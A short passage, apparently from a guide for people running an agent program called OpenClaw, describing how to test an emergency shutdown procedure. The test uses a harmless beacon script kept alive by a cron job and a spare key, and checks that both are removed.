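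The owner should test the procedure before an emergency. For a simple test, the owner starts a harmless background script that sends a signal to the second machine every minute, adds a cron job that restarts the script if it stops, and creates a spare key with no important permissions. The owner then follows the procedure. Once the firewall is open again, the second machine should receive no signals for at least an hour, and the spare key should no longer work. If the signals return, the procedure has missed the cron job. The owner should repeat the test after major OpenClaw updates, since these can change where the program stores its jobs.
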